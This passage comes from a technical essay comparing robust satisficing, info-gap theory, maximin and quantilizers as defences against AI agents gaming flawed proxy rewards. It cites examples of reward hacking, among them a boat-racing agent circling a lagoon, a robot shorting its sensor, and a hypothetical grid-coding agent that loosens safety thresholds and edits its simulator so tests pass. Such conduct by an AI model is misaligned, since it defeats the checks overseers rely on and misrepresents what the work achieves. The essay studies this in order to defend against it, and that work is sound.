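Σ R(s, a) · u(s, a) ≥ τ

Here ℓ measures how far p is from the estimate. If the estimate is wrong, the plan may include more visits to a rewarding situation than the agent can make. A small kₛ keeps that overcount small. At the highest achievable target, the method returns the ordinary optimal policy.

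Ruan and colleagues compared the method with an ordinary (nominal) model, a robust model that optimises the worst case over a set of transition probabilities, and a distributionally robust model that does so over a set of distributions. They used three small simulated problems: swimming against a river's current, deciding when to replace a machine, and moving around a grid. In one river test, they gave each model the correct transitions, then ran the resulting policies on 1,000 altered versions of the river. The last column below is each model's prediction plus the median gap they report.

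| Model | Setting | Predicted return | Median return under altered transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | none | 58.6 | 54.2 |
| Robust satisficing | τ at 90% of the optimum | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| Robust satisficing | τ at 80% of the optimum | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| Distributionally robust | radius 0.3 | 41.0 | 53.9 |
| Robust | radius 0.3 | 38.6 | 54.2 |
| Robust | radius 1.5 | 11.3 | 54.3 |

Ruan and colleagues correctly emphasise that their policies usually achieve the predicted returns, even though these predictions are much higher than those of the robust models. But the policies earned almost the same median return, and the nominal policy did slightly better than the robust satisficing ones. In this test, robust satisficing mainly gave a more realistic forecast. The better evidence for its policies comes from another river test, in which the models had to estimate the transitions from small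 samples. There, robust satisficing beat the alternatives in most cases, both on average and in the worst 10% to 30% of outcomes.

Neither test involves a mistaken reward. If R were a flawed proxy, the second condition would treat it as correct, and the agent could reach τ by gaming it.

The derivation above suggests a version for reward errors. It treats the transitions as known and minimises Σ w(s, a) · u(s, a), the weighted time that the agent spends where the proxy is doubtful, subject to the proxy return reaching τ. This is an ordinary linear programme. The transition version is much harder to solve. With 17 situations and 17 actions, a commercial solver took over nine minutes, though Ruan and colleagues' fastest algorithm took about three seconds.

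### Extensions to errors in the reward

Several newer methods come closer to the problem of a mistaken reward. In *Robust Bayesian Satisficing*, Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2023) study a learner that must discover the reward function by trial, under conditions that differ from those it expected. However, each trial returns a noisy reading of the true reward, which designers with only a proxy don't have. *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing* (Sim, Tang and colleagues, 2025) allows for errors in the estimated parameters of a reward function. This is closer to a learned reward model, but the errors it covers are mistakes in predicting quantities such as demand or price. It doesn't cover a reward that leaves out something people value.

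Research on learned rewards has tended to use other rules. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, collect all the reward functions that fit the feedback and optimise for the worst of them. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also optimises for the worst case, within a ball of fixed size around an estimated utility function. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) does use targets, proposing that a chatbot's answers need only score above a threshold, such as −12 on a harmlessness scale from −36 to 0. But it has no fragility measure, so an answer that passes the threshold by exploiting the scoring model counts as acceptable.

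The error weights could come from data instead of the designers' suspicions. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (Zhao, Jiang and Qi, 2026) does this for forecasts with conformal calibration, which tests a predictor on unseen cases and records the size of its errors. If 95% of the recorded errors are below some level, the error on a new case of the same kind has about a 95% chance of being below that level. The paper uses this error scale as the distance in the fragility rule, so k becomes the overrun in cost per unit of calibrated forecast error. In simulated packing problems, the framework beat two other robust methods by 23.2% to 97.7% and nearly matched a planner that treated the forecast as correct.

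Designers could try the same with a reward model by asking experts to grade a sample of ordinary answers and comparing the grades with the model's scores. But the guarantee depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases, and training against the reward model undermines this by favouring unusual answers with high scores. On BaitBench's two numerical tasks, for example, the median gap between hidden and public error was more than 80 times as large in hacked runs as in honest ones, so an error scale calibrated on honest runs would be far too small for hacked ones.

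## Whether robust satisficing is maximin under another name

To measure how much error a policy can withstand, designers have to compute its lowest return over an error set, the same quantity that maximin compares. If info-gap theory is only maximin with new terminology, designers who already train against a worst case gain nothing by switching to it.

Ben-Haim's 2006 book presents info-gap decision theory as radically different from all other theories of decision under uncertainty. But Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, proved in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007) that info-gap robustness is a special case of Wald's maximin.

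### Sniedovich's theorem

In ordinary maximin, the designers choose a policy, and an imaginary opponent called Nature then picks the worst true reward from a fixed error set. The payoff is the policy's return. Sniedovich keeps this game but changes the moves and the payoff:

1. The designers choose a policy π together with a horizon α.
2. Nature picks a reward function R from the error set U(α).
3. The payoff is α if J(π; R) ≥ τ, and minus infinity if J(π; R) < τ.

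Written as a formula, with σ for the payoff, the designers solve

max over π and α of [ min over R in U(α) of σ(π, α, R) ]

If the policy reaches τ under every reward in U(α), the payoff is α whichever reward Nature picks. If the policy misses τ under any of them, Nature picks a reward where it misses and the payoff is minus infinity. The designers therefore choose the most robust policy and name its robustness, which is the largest α at which it reaches τ under every reward in U(α).

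Policy B from the earlier example scores 8 on the proxy and has an error weight of 2, and the target here is 3. If the designers name α = 2, B's lowest return is 4 and the payoff is 2. At α = 2.5 the lowest return is exactly 3 and the payoff is 2.5. At α = 2.6 the lowest return is 2.8, so Nature can make B miss the target and the payoff is minus infinity. The designers' highest possible payoff is 2.5 with B, 2 with A and 1.7 with C, so they choose B, as they would under the info-gap rule.

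The minus infinity comes from a later version of the theorem, in *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis* (Sniedovich, 2011). In the 2007 version, the payoff is α if the requirement holds and 0 if it fails. Both versions give the same answer whenever some policy reaches the target on the proxy.

Ben-Haim had argued that info-gap is not a form of maximin, because its error sets usually grow without limit and so there is no worst case. The theorem avoids this objection because Nature chooses only from U(α) for the α that the designers named, and each of those sets has a worst member.

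The theorem is correct but very general. The 2011 version covers every problem of maximising a quantity subject to a requirement that must hold for all values of something uncertain. The fragility rule also has this form if the designers choose a policy and a slope k, and the payoff is −k when the guarantee holds and minus infinity when it fails. Yet at τ = 6 the fragility rule picks B, while info-gap picks C, the suspected hack. Two rules can therefore both be maximin in Sniedovich's sense and still choose different policies.

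The payoff in the theorem is an amount of error (or a slope), whereas designers who use ordinary maximin compare returns, so they can't tell from the theorem whether switching rules would change the policy they deploy.

### Ben-Haim's reply

The two sides mean different things by equivalence. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), a series critical of the theory, counts info-gap as equivalent to maximin if some maximin model with the same ingredients always gives the same results. The theorem provides such a model. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* (Sniedovich, 2010) adds that info-gap robustness also equals the radius of stability, an established measure of how far a system can move from its nominal state before it loses a required property.

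Ben-Haim (2010) instead compares the decisions people make when they follow robust satisficing and maximin. If the decisions sometimes differ, the rules are not identical, and Ben-Haim shows that they can differ whenever two robustness curves cross.

Suppose the designers of A, B and C believe that the error could be as large as 2, and they need a return of 6. With maximin at α = 2, they deploy B, which guarantees 4, compared with 3 for A and 0 for C. With robust satisficing at τ = 6, they deploy C. Although they know that no policy can guarantee 6 if the error reaches 2, Ben-Haim argues that they should still prefer the policy that guarantees 6 over the widest range of errors. C does so for errors up to 1.4, and B only for errors up to 1.

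Ben-Haim is right that the two rules can pick different options, but here robust satisficing picks the suspected hack. The reverse happens if the designers believe that the error is at most 1 and need a return of only 3. Maximin then picks C, which guarantees 10, and robust satisficing picks B.

Ben-Haim and Demertzis (2015), in *Decision making in times of uncertainty*, give an example with a bank that has to choose between two loan portfolios. The first is worth more if the bank's estimates of default rates are correct, but those estimates have error margins of 10 and 15 percentage points for low-risk and high-risk borrowers, against 5 and 8 for the second. The robustness curves cross at a value of about 0.65, where the errors are about twice these margins. (The inputs given in the paper produce this crossing only if the two repayment plans for high-risk borrowers are swapped.)

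A bank that needs a value of at least 0.7 chooses the first portfolio under robust satisficing. Under maximin, it chooses the first portfolio if it expects errors of less than about twice the margins, and the second if it expects larger ones.

*Monetary policy under uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, Akram and Eitrheim, 2007) also points out that the robust-satisficing policy is never less robust than the maximin policy and can be more robust, which is true by definition. The maximin policy never has a lower guaranteed return at the chosen horizon than the robust-satisficing policy, and neither fact is a reason to prefer one rule over the other.

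Ben-Haim's second argument is that maximin needs an estimate of α, and people facing severe uncertainty often have none. They may still know the lowest result they can accept, perhaps because a law or a contract fixes it, so they can use robust satisficing but not maximin. This difference matters in practice, but from robust satisficing they learn only how much error the chosen policy can withstand, not whether the actual error is smaller. Ben-Haim accepts this and treats how much robustness is enough as a value judgement.

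Ben-Haim also concedes that an observer can always describe a robust satisficer as following maximin, by assuming a suitable belief about α, and a maximin decision-maker as a robust satisficer, by assuming a suitable requirement. *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* (Ben-Haim, 2016) calls this the modeller's equivalence. Decision-makers don't have the observer's freedom, because they shouldn't change their beliefs about the error just to make the maximin result acceptable. Their choice of rule depends on whether they are more confident in their judgement of what is possible or of what they need.

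The same paper gives a more general condition under which the most robust option is also the one most likely to succeed. For problems with one uncertain number, two options rank the same by robustness as by probability of success exactly when the error sets are "coherent" with the true probabilities. Roughly, this means that the sets allow more room for error where error is more likely.

Ben-Haim argues that experience or natural selection favours coherent error sets, even when the probabilities are unknown, because those who choose badly fail more often. For example, a foraging animal with a poor sense of its risks starves. But designers whose agent games its grader may see an excellent score, which gives them no reason to correct their error weights.

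### One family of policies

The conceded point has a short proof. Troffaes and Gosling (2011) published the result for expected losses in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, and it is restated here for rewards.

Let m(π, α) be the lowest return of policy π over the error set U(α). Let v(α) be the highest m(π, α) over all policies, which is the best return the designers can guarantee at horizon α. Since the error sets are nested, v never rises as α grows. Assume that v is continuous and strictly decreasing, and that the best policies and the largest safe horizons exist.

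The claim is that, for any horizon a, maximin at horizon a and robust satisficing at target τ = v(a) select exactly the same policies.

1. No policy has a robustness above a. At any larger horizon, even the best policy guarantees less than v(a), which is the target.
2. Every maximin policy at a is a robust-satisficing policy. It guarantees v(a) = τ at horizon a, so its robustness is at least a, and by step 1 no policy can do better.
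3. Every robust-satisficing policy is a maximin policy at a. Its robustness must be a, because the maximin policy achieves that much. It therefore guarantees at least τ = v(a) at horizon a, and no policy can guarantee more than v(a) there.

For each target below, the matched horizon is the highest robustness among policies A, B and C.

| Target τ | Matched horizon α | Lowest return of A | Lowest return of B | Lowest return of C | Choice under both rules |
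|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 5.2 | **6** | C |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | **3** | −5 | B |
| 1 | 4 | **1** | 0 | −20 | A |

Robust satisficing moves from C to B to A as the target falls from 20, and maximin does the same as the horizon grows from 0. The disagreements Ben-Haim describes occur when the target and the horizon don't match. For an error of 2, the matching target is 4, so designers who demand 6 are acting as if the error were only 1.4.

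The proof holds for error sets of any shape and for policies that randomise. When the errors lie in a ball, for example, the most robust mixture for τ = 3 withstands an error of about 3.6, and maximin at that horizon selects the same mixture.

Troffaes and Gosling apply the result to customs inspectors who must decide how many animals to test in a herd of 250. If the inspectors will accept an expected loss of up to 3 million units, the most robust plan is to test 10 animals, which keeps the expected loss within that limit as long as each animal's chance of infection is at most 0.148%. By their theorem, inspectors who instead assume that the chance of infection could be as high as 0.148% and minimise the worst expected loss will also test 10.

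They also prove that, under the same kind of condition, info-gap never selects a dominated option, one that some alternative beats under every possibility considered. This does not help against proxy gaming, because the error set always includes the case in which the proxy is accurate. C is the best policy in that case, so no alternative dominates it.

*The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) notes that planners can rewrite classical robust problems as a search for the largest uncertainty set over which a plan still meets a target. Designers can therefore also use maximin software for robust satisficing. For a target of 3, they might first try α = 2, where the best guaranteed return is 4, then α = 3, where it is 2, and then α = 2.5, where it is 3.

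### Where the proof needs its conditions

Step 1 fails if v stops falling. Suppose the designers can also shut the system down for a guaranteed return of 0, which is the most they can guarantee once α reaches 5. Maximin at α = 5 ranks shutting down and deploying A equally, because A's lowest return there is also 0. Robust satisficing with a target of 0 ranks shutting down higher, because A falls short of the target once the error exceeds 5 and shutting down never does. Troffaes and Gosling give a similar example and think any reasonable person would agree with info-gap's ranking.

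Designers who start from a target and look for the matching horizon need v to be continuous, because if it jumps, some targets have no matching horizon. This happens in the first payoff table, where the plain policy returned 5 with an accurate proxy and 4 with a flawed one, and the top scorer returned 10 and 2. The error set grows in a single step, so the best guaranteed return drops from 10 to 4. With a target of 5, both policies succeed if the proxy is accurate and fail if it is flawed, so they are equally robust and the info-gap rule ranks them equally. Maximin picks the top scorer before the step and the plain policy after it. Troffaes and Gosling favor maximin in such cases.

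For the error sets used with A, B and C, each policy's lowest return is a downward-sloping straight line. The highest of several such lines is continuous and strictly falling, so the conditions hold as long as every policy has some exposure to doubtful rewards.

### Why the proof does not cover fragility

In the proof, the target τ equals the return that the chosen policy guarantees at the matched horizon. The fragility rule only requires the policy to reach τ when the error is zero, so the policy does not have to guarantee τ at any larger horizon.

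The fragility rule can pick a policy that maximin would never pick. Suppose a fourth policy, D, has a proxy score of 6 and an error weight of 1.8. At τ = 6, D has the lowest fragility of the four, since A misses the target and B has a weight of 2. But B has a higher guaranteed return than D for every α below 10, and A does for every α above 1.25, so D is not a maximin choice at any horizon. By the proof, it is also not an info-gap choice at any positive robustness.

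Mixing policies removes this gap. Kurtz and van Parys (2026) prove in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* that the fragility rule always has a solution that is also a worst-case solution at some radius, if the possible errors are bounded and the problem is convex, which here means that the designers may mix policies. They conclude that such rules are "robust formulations in disguise".

The example puts no bound on the errors but still agrees with their theorem. The least fragile mixture of A and B for τ = 6 is also a maximin choice at α = 3, where A, B and all their mixtures guarantee a return of 2.

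The same target of 6 therefore leads to very different degrees of caution. It corresponds to a maximin horizon of 1.4 under info-gap and 3 under the fragility rule with mixing. The fragility rule avoids the hack at this target because its horizon is larger, and maximin at that horizon would avoid the hack too.

In some problems, targets and radii also match exactly for the fragility rule. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) proves this for a seller who is unsure how much buyers will pay. Every revenue target has a radius at which worst-case optimisation gives the same selling mechanism, and every radius has such a target.

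### Which number to hold fixed

At matched settings, info-gap robustness gives no more protection against proxy gaming than maximin does, even against a hack that the designers have not seen yet. Suppose they have chosen B at the matched settings α = 2 and τ = 4. A new policy replaces B under maximin if it guarantees more than 4 at α = 2, and under robust satisficing if it still guarantees 4 at some α above 2. These tests are equivalent, so a hack with an error weight of 10 replaces B under either rule if its proxy score is above 24.

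Any advantage of robust satisficing must therefore come from τ being easier to set well than α. Kurtz and van Parys give one reason why α is hard to set. Many machine-learning predictions are usually accurate, but their provable error bounds are far larger than the typical error. If the designers used such a bound, say α = 10, the best guaranteed return among A, B and C would be −5, and under maximin they would shut the system down. A smaller α would be a guess. Whether τ is easier to set well depends on whether the designers have a meaningful level to aim for.

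Fixing α and fixing τ also have different effects when the available policies change. Suppose the designers keep α = 2 and τ = 4, and further training produces a better honest policy with a score of 12 and a weight of 2. Both rules select it. Then the search finds a hack with a score of 32 and a weight of 10. Maximin switches to the hack, because at α = 2 the hack guarantees 12 and the honest policy guarantees 8. Robust satisficing keeps the honest policy, which at τ = 4 has a robustness of 4, compared with 2.8 for the hack. A hack with a weight of 10 would need a score above 28 to displace the honest policy under maximin, and above 44 under robust satisficing.

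This doesn't contradict the proof. With the better honest policy, the horizon that matches τ = 4 rose from 2 to 4, so the fixed target automatically made the designers more cautious. That is useful if a wider search also tends to find larger errors. But if the designers knew that the error could not exceed 2, they would be right to switch to the hack, which would return at least 12. The effect also depends on τ not being tied to the best proxy score.

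If the target stays fixed when the task gets harder, robust satisficing can pick the hack. Suppose the scores of A and B drop by 3, to 2 and 5, while the hack C still scores 20. With α = 2, maximin picks B, which guarantees 1, compared with 0 for A and C. With τ = 4, A's score is below the target, B has a robustness of 0.5 and C has 1.6, so robust satisficing picks C. To avoid this, the designers would have to lower the target when honest work can no longer comfortably reach it.

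## What robustness around a proxy says about the true reward

At a target of 6, policy C, the suspected hack, is safe for errors up to 1.4 and policy B only for errors up to 1. This doesn't show that C is more likely than B to be acceptable, because the designers don't know whether the actual error is that small.

### A ball around the estimate

If each point on a map represents a possible true reward, and one of those points is the proxy, then a policy's robustness is the radius of the largest circle centred on the proxy within which the policy reaches its target at every point. This is the radius of stability, a measure from about 1960 intended for small disturbances around a known state. Sniedovich (2012), in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, objects to using it for severe uncertainty, where the estimate may be little better than a guess.

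Sniedovich's invariance theorem formalizes the objection. Once the circle touches the nearest point of failure, the policy's robustness is the same whether it fails everywhere beyond that point or nowhere else. Sniedovich calls this outer region "No Man's Land" in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*.

Another review in the same series compares two options whose losses must stay below a limit. The loss from one option rises steadily with distance from the estimate, so it stays below the limit only near the estimate. The loss from the other falls with distance and is below the limit over most of the map. Info-gap ranks the first option as more robust.

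In *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*, Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013) reviewed how ecologists use the theory. They also listed its local nature as a concern, along with its sensitivity to the initial estimate, the arbitrary settings of its error models, and the ad hoc use of judgements about what is plausible. They found that ecologists applied it almost entirely to errors in a model's parameters and typically ignored errors in the model's structure, which can be just as severe. A proxy that counts publications but omits originality has a structural error.

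### A larger radius with more failures

Sniedovich's example does not carry over directly to rewards, because a policy's return is linear in the reward function. Suppose a policy reaches its target on the proxy, but some error in the proxy would make it miss. The opposite error, with every sign reversed, would then raise its return, so the policy would still reach the target. If the opposite of every possible error is equally possible, a policy that reaches its target on the proxy can't miss it under more than half of the possible rewards.

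Hacks break the symmetry of an error range centered on the proxy score. Suppose policy B scores 8 on the proxy with an error weight of 2, and policy C, the suspected hack, scores 20 with a weight of 10. If each policy's true return can lie anywhere within four error weights of its score, C's range includes returns from 20 to 60, which are higher than its proxy score. If the designers are sure that C's score can only be inflated, they should remove the part of the range above 20.

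| Policy | Robustness at τ = 6 | Possible true returns | Share of the range below 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0 to 16 | 37.5% |
| C, errors in both directions | 1.4 | −20 to 60 | 32.5% |
| C, inflated score only | 1.4 | −20 to 20 | 65% |

The more robust policy also fails on a smaller share of its range when errors can go in both directions. But when the score is inflated, C fails on most of its range and is still more robust than B. If the hack could do far more damage, with returns as low as −200, C would fail on 94% of its range and its robustness would still be 1.4.

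A hard search favours policies that the proxy overrates, so inflated scores are to be expected. The ball is centred on the proxy, but gaming occurs where the true reward is far from the proxy. Even if a policy can withstand ten times the error typical of honest runs, errors like those in BaitBench's hacked runs would be far outside its radius.

### Ben-Haim's answer

Ben-Haim (2010), in *Frequently Asked Questions about info-gap decision theory*, replies that the analysis is not local, because an info-gap model is a family of error sets that usually grows without limit. If all the error weights are positive and there are finitely many situations and actions, every reward function does belong to U(α) for some α. But C's robustness at a target of 6 depends only on the sets up to α = 1.4.

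The full robustness curve is a better defence because it gives the lowest return at every horizon, including those beyond the first failure. At α = 4, for example, the lowest return is −20 for C and 0 for B. However, the curve doesn't show how many of the possible rewards at each horizon cause a failure.

Sniedovich also argues that the theory's assumptions conflict. If the estimate is a wild guess, there is no reason to expect the truth to be near it. An analyst who assumes that the truth is probably near it has made a judgement about likelihood and is no longer treating the uncertainty as severe. Ben-Haim can decline to say where the truth lies without contradicting himself, but then a large radius is not evidence that a policy will succeed.

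The objection defeats that inference, but it doesn't supply a better rule for rewards. A worst-case analysis over every conceivable reward function would be useless, since every policy scores terribly under some reward function. Designers need to know something about which errors are possible, whichever rule they use.

### When robustness tracks the probability of success

Ben-Haim (2012) makes the more modest claim that robust decisions are "sometimes good probabilistic bets", and supports it with "proxy theorems", in which robustness stands in for the probability of success. This use of "proxy" is unrelated to proxy rewards.

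The main theorem compares two options with positive, finite robustness. It has three further conditions:

- The outcome depends on a single uncertain number, and an increase in that number never helps in some cases and hurts in others.
- The error sets are nested, and their relevant edge moves without jumps as the horizon grows.
- The error sets are coherent with the true probabilities.

Each option has a threshold at which the uncertain number would make it fail. The error sets are coherent if the option more likely to stay on the safe side of its threshold also has more room between the edge of its error set and that threshold, at the horizons where the two options reach their limits. When the sets are coherent, robustness ranks the options as probability does.

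Coherence holds automatically when neither the error sets nor the probabilities depend on the choice, as in Ben-Haim's foraging example. An animal is at a site that will certainly yield 1 unit of energy over a full session. Another site has an estimated yield of 1.1, with an error of about 0.1. The animal can move there after 10% or 40% of the session, and it needs a minimum amount of energy to survive the night. The figures below follow from Ben-Haim's formulas.

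| Energy needed | Time of move | Robustness | Yield needed from the second site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | after 10% | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | after 40% | **2.7** | **0.83** |
| 1.05 | after 10% | **0.4** | **1.06** |
| 1.05 | after 40% | 0.2 | 1.08 |

If the animal needs 0.90, moving late works in every case where moving early works, and in some others, so it is at least as likely to succeed whatever the probabilities are. If the animal needs 1.05, moving early has the same advantage over moving late. In both cases, the more robust choice is the one that requires less from the uncertain site.

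The same argument applies to policies that rely to different degrees on one doubtful reward. Suppose the only unknown is how much a grader over-rewards neat formatting. If one policy reaches the target at every level of over-rewarding where another policy does, the first is at least as likely to be acceptable.

Ben-Haim also gives an example in which the theorem can fail. In its simplest case, a loss must not exceed 1, and the decision-maker chooses a number r. The probability of success, 1 − e^(−r), rises with r. But the decision-maker's error sets run from 0 to r times the horizon, so robustness is 1/r. Raising r from 1 to 2 therefore halves the robustness but increases the probability of success from 63% to 86%. The decision-maker believes that a larger r makes the loss more uncertain, when it concentrates the loss near zero. Designers would make a similar mistake if they gave a hack a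 small error weight because its scores looked consistent.

A more common difficulty is that each policy has its own source of error, so B and C each succeed under some rewards where the other fails. As Ben-Haim points out, the robustness ranking places no general constraint on their probabilities of reaching the target in this case. Suppose B's error never exceeds one error weight, so B always returns at least 6. Suppose C has a 40% chance of being as good as its score, and is otherwise a hack with a true return of 0. C is more robust, even though B is certain to reach the target and C has only a 40% chance.

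Ben-Haim's remedy is to combine many uncertainties into one number. In the example closest to an unknown reward, an employer offers a contract without knowing the worker's utility function or the exact probabilities of different outcomes. Ben-Haim combines these unknowns into one uncertain number and shows that the error sets are coherent with a wide range of distributions, but acknowledges that they are not coherent with many others.

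Designers could do the same by treating a policy's return as the uncertain number. But both the range of that number, J(π; R̂) ± α · W(π), and its probabilities depend on the policy, so coherence is no longer automatic. It depends on whether the error weights match the real chances of a hack, which the designers don't know.

In a 2009 thesis at the Technion, Lior Davidovitch concluded that strong theorems of this kind should be "very rare" when the uncertainty has several dimensions. Ben-Haim notes that even where such a theorem holds, success may be unlikely, because the probability being maximised might be very small.

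### Counting possibilities without probabilities

The shares in the table for B and C measure how much of the range fails, which the radius does not measure. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, examine a version of robust satisficing that counts possibilities this way. It comes from Robust Decision Making, a method that researchers at the RAND Corporation developed around 2000. Analysts simulate policies in many possible futures and look for a policy that performs acceptably across a wide range of them. One study of climate taxes and subsidies used 1,611 combinations of assumptions.

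The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad do not assess info-gap theory, and they set aside uncertainty about what is valuable. The applications to rewards below therefore extend their arguments.

Their first challenge is that the method may rely on the probabilities it claims to do without. The argument runs as follows:

1. A policy that is best under one probability distribution may be poor under many others that the evidence allows, and this is the reason to want robustness.
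2. The word "many" is essential. If one unfavourable distribution were enough to reject a policy, there might be no policy left to choose.
3. Saying that a policy does badly under many distributions, or under more of them than another policy, requires a measure of the size of a set of distributions.
4. Such a measure is a probability distribution over probability distributions.
5. Averaging over it gives one precise probability for every event. If "C has a 30% chance of being a hack" and "C has a 70% chance of being a hack" get equal weight, the average is 50%.
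6. The analysts therefore have the precise probabilities that they said the evidence could not support.

Mogensen and Thorstad reject step 4. A measure over a set is a probability only if exactly one member of the set is correct. According to the philosopher James Joyce, vague evidence can justify a vague state of belief, represented by a whole set of distributions. In that case no single distribution in the set is correct, so a measure of the set's size is not the probability that it contains the correct one.

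Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure how persuasive this answer is. Researchers who use the method often describe probabilities as unknown, which suggests that a correct distribution exists. The answer also fails when analysts count possible futures instead of distributions, because exactly one future will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad find the objection harder to avoid in that case.

Counting possible true rewards has the same problem if exactly one of them is the true reward. Joyce's view would help only if the designers' wishes were so unsettled that no single reward function captured them.

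Info-gap theory avoids the argument at step 3 because it uses a radius and never measures the size of a set. Ben-Haim stresses that the theory does not assume a uniform distribution, and that an info-gap model is consistent with infinitely many distributions. For the same reason, a large radius gives little information about the chance of success. In a 2011 report quoted in *Second Call for The Reassessment of the Use and Promotion of Info-Gap*, Keith Hayes warned that analysts who choose info-gap to avoid specifying probabilities may be disappointed, because they still have to say how plausible different parameter values are in order to identify a robust strategy.

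### Why aim for good enough

In their second challenge, Mogensen and Thorstad accept that robustness matters but ask why it should be combined with satisficing. Robustness does not require a target. Under a rule that Martin Starr proposed in 1966, the decision-maker chooses the option that is best, not merely acceptable, under the largest share of probability distributions. Simon's case for satisficing doesn't answer the challenge, because it concerns when to stop searching for options, whereas robust satisficing compares options already identified. The preference for "good enough" therefore needs a separate justification.

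They find one in voting theory. If each probability distribution is a voter, Starr's rule is plurality voting, where each voter names one favourite, and robust satisficing is approval voting, where each voter supports every option that meets the target.

Plurality voting can split a majority between similar options. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy to a tax alone. If the ballot lists two versions of the combined policy and its supporters split evenly, each version gets 30% and the tax wins with 40%. Under approval voting, most supporters of one version would presumably approve of the other too, so a combined policy would still win.

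A fixed target has an advantage in a search over policies, which can produce many near-copies of the same honest policy. Under Starr's rule, the possible rewards could be split among the copies, so that a single hack wins. Under a fixed target, adding a copy doesn't change whether any other policy is acceptable. Info-gap robustness shares this advantage, because a policy's robustness at a fixed target doesn't depend on the alternatives.

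The target has to be an absolute level for this to work. Users of Robust Decision Making usually call a policy satisfactory if it comes close to the best available policy in each future, so adding a policy can change which of the others count as satisfactory. Mogensen and Thorstad reject that standard and add that an absolute level suits catastrophes better, since a runaway greenhouse effect would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it.

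With a fixed target, adding an option cannot make a different option win, but the new option can still win. If a wider search finds a hack that appears acceptable under more of the possible rewards than any honest policy, approval voting selects the hack. Mogensen and Thorstad concede that approval voting may be worse than other voting methods that, like plurality voting, need no threshold. Their argument therefore favours robust satisficing over Starr's rule, but not over every rule that combines optimising with a concern for robustness.

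## Reward errors limited by what is known of ordinary behaviour

Designers who don't know where a proxy is least reliable might assume that any of its scores could be wrong by up to α. These equal error weights give every policy the same sensitivity (1 for a single decision, 1/(1 − γ) for an endless task), so the most robust policy at any target is the one with the highest proxy return. For a single decision with a target of 3, policies A, B and C would have a robustness of 2, 5 and 17, making C, the suspected hack, the most robust by a wide margin. Neither robust satisficing nor maximin gives any protection with this error set.

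Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) considered and rejected this assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They study agents that observe a corrupt reward because of bugs, faulty sensors or tampering. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game circles a lagoon, hits the same targets repeatedly and loses every race. In another, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In such cases the observed reward is high and the true reward is close to zero. To cover such errors, α would have to be about as large as the whole reward scale, and no policy can guarantee much when α is that large.

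Assuming nothing about the errors doesn't help either. Everitt and colleagues prove that if every true reward function and every corruption is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. Their proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world where, if rewards run from 0 to 1, a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, just as the robot can't tell whether the reward for showering or the reward for baking cakes is false, so it behaves the same way in both. Its two regrets add up to the difference between the best and worst possible returns, so at least one of them must be at least half that difference.

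### Ordinary behaviour as an anchor

Designers usually know more about ordinary behaviour than about extremes, and ordinary behaviour is often safe even when the proxy is poor. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give the example of a coding agent that runs an electricity grid. Its proxy counts outages and checks that the code passes simulation tests. Random changes to the code would do little harm, because reviewers would reject them. But a very capable agent might reduce the outage count by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and then edit the simulator so that the tests still pass.

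Under their conditions, a capable agent that fully maximises the proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an enormous amount of information about the true reward. They also prove that even a proxy with very little information can improve on a safe baseline if the optimiser is suitably penalised for moving away from that baseline. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It establishes only that some proxy and penalty will work, so designers still need a way to decide how far to move from the baseline.

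One way is to build the error set from the reference policy. Consider a single decision, where an action can also be a complete plan. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the *hidden cost* of action a, the amount by which the proxy overrates it. Suppose the designers assume only that the hidden cost averages at most α when the reference policy acts:

U(α) = { R̂ − c : c(a) ≥ 0 for every a, and Σ π_ref(a) · c(a) ≤ α }

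The proxy reward could still overrate an action by a million times α if the reference policy takes that action only once in a million decisions. Hacks fit this description because they are rare in ordinary behaviour and badly overrated.

For any policy π, the worst reward in this set puts the whole cost on the action whose probability π has increased by the largest factor. So the lowest return again has the form J(π; R̂) − α · W(π), but now

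W(π) = max over a of π(a) / π_ref(a)

The reference policy has W = 1. A policy that always takes an action that the reference policy takes with probability 0.02 has W = 50. A policy that takes any action the reference policy never takes has no guarantee, because nothing limits the reward error for that action.

### Taylor's theorem

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced the *quantilizer*, a policy suited to this situation. It ranks the reference policy's actions by proxy score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability, and samples from them in their original proportions. At q = 1 it imitates the reference policy, and as q approaches zero it approaches always taking the highest-scoring action that the reference policy ever takes.

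Taylor proved two things about it:

- **Guarantee.** Whatever the hidden costs are, a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the reference policy.
- **Optimality.** No other policy with this guarantee has a higher expected proxy score.

The guarantee holds because a quantilizer never takes an action more than 1/q times as often as the reference policy does. Every policy with the guarantee must respect the same limit, because a policy that exceeded it for some action would break the guarantee if that action were the only harmful one. The highest-scoring policy within these limits gives the best-scoring actions as much probability as they are allowed until no probability is left. A quantilizer does this, so it is optimal among policies with the guarantee.

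MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and whose objective ignores whether it causes a crash. If a human trader's ordinary behaviour would cause a crash once in a million decisions, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% would cause one at most once in 10,000.

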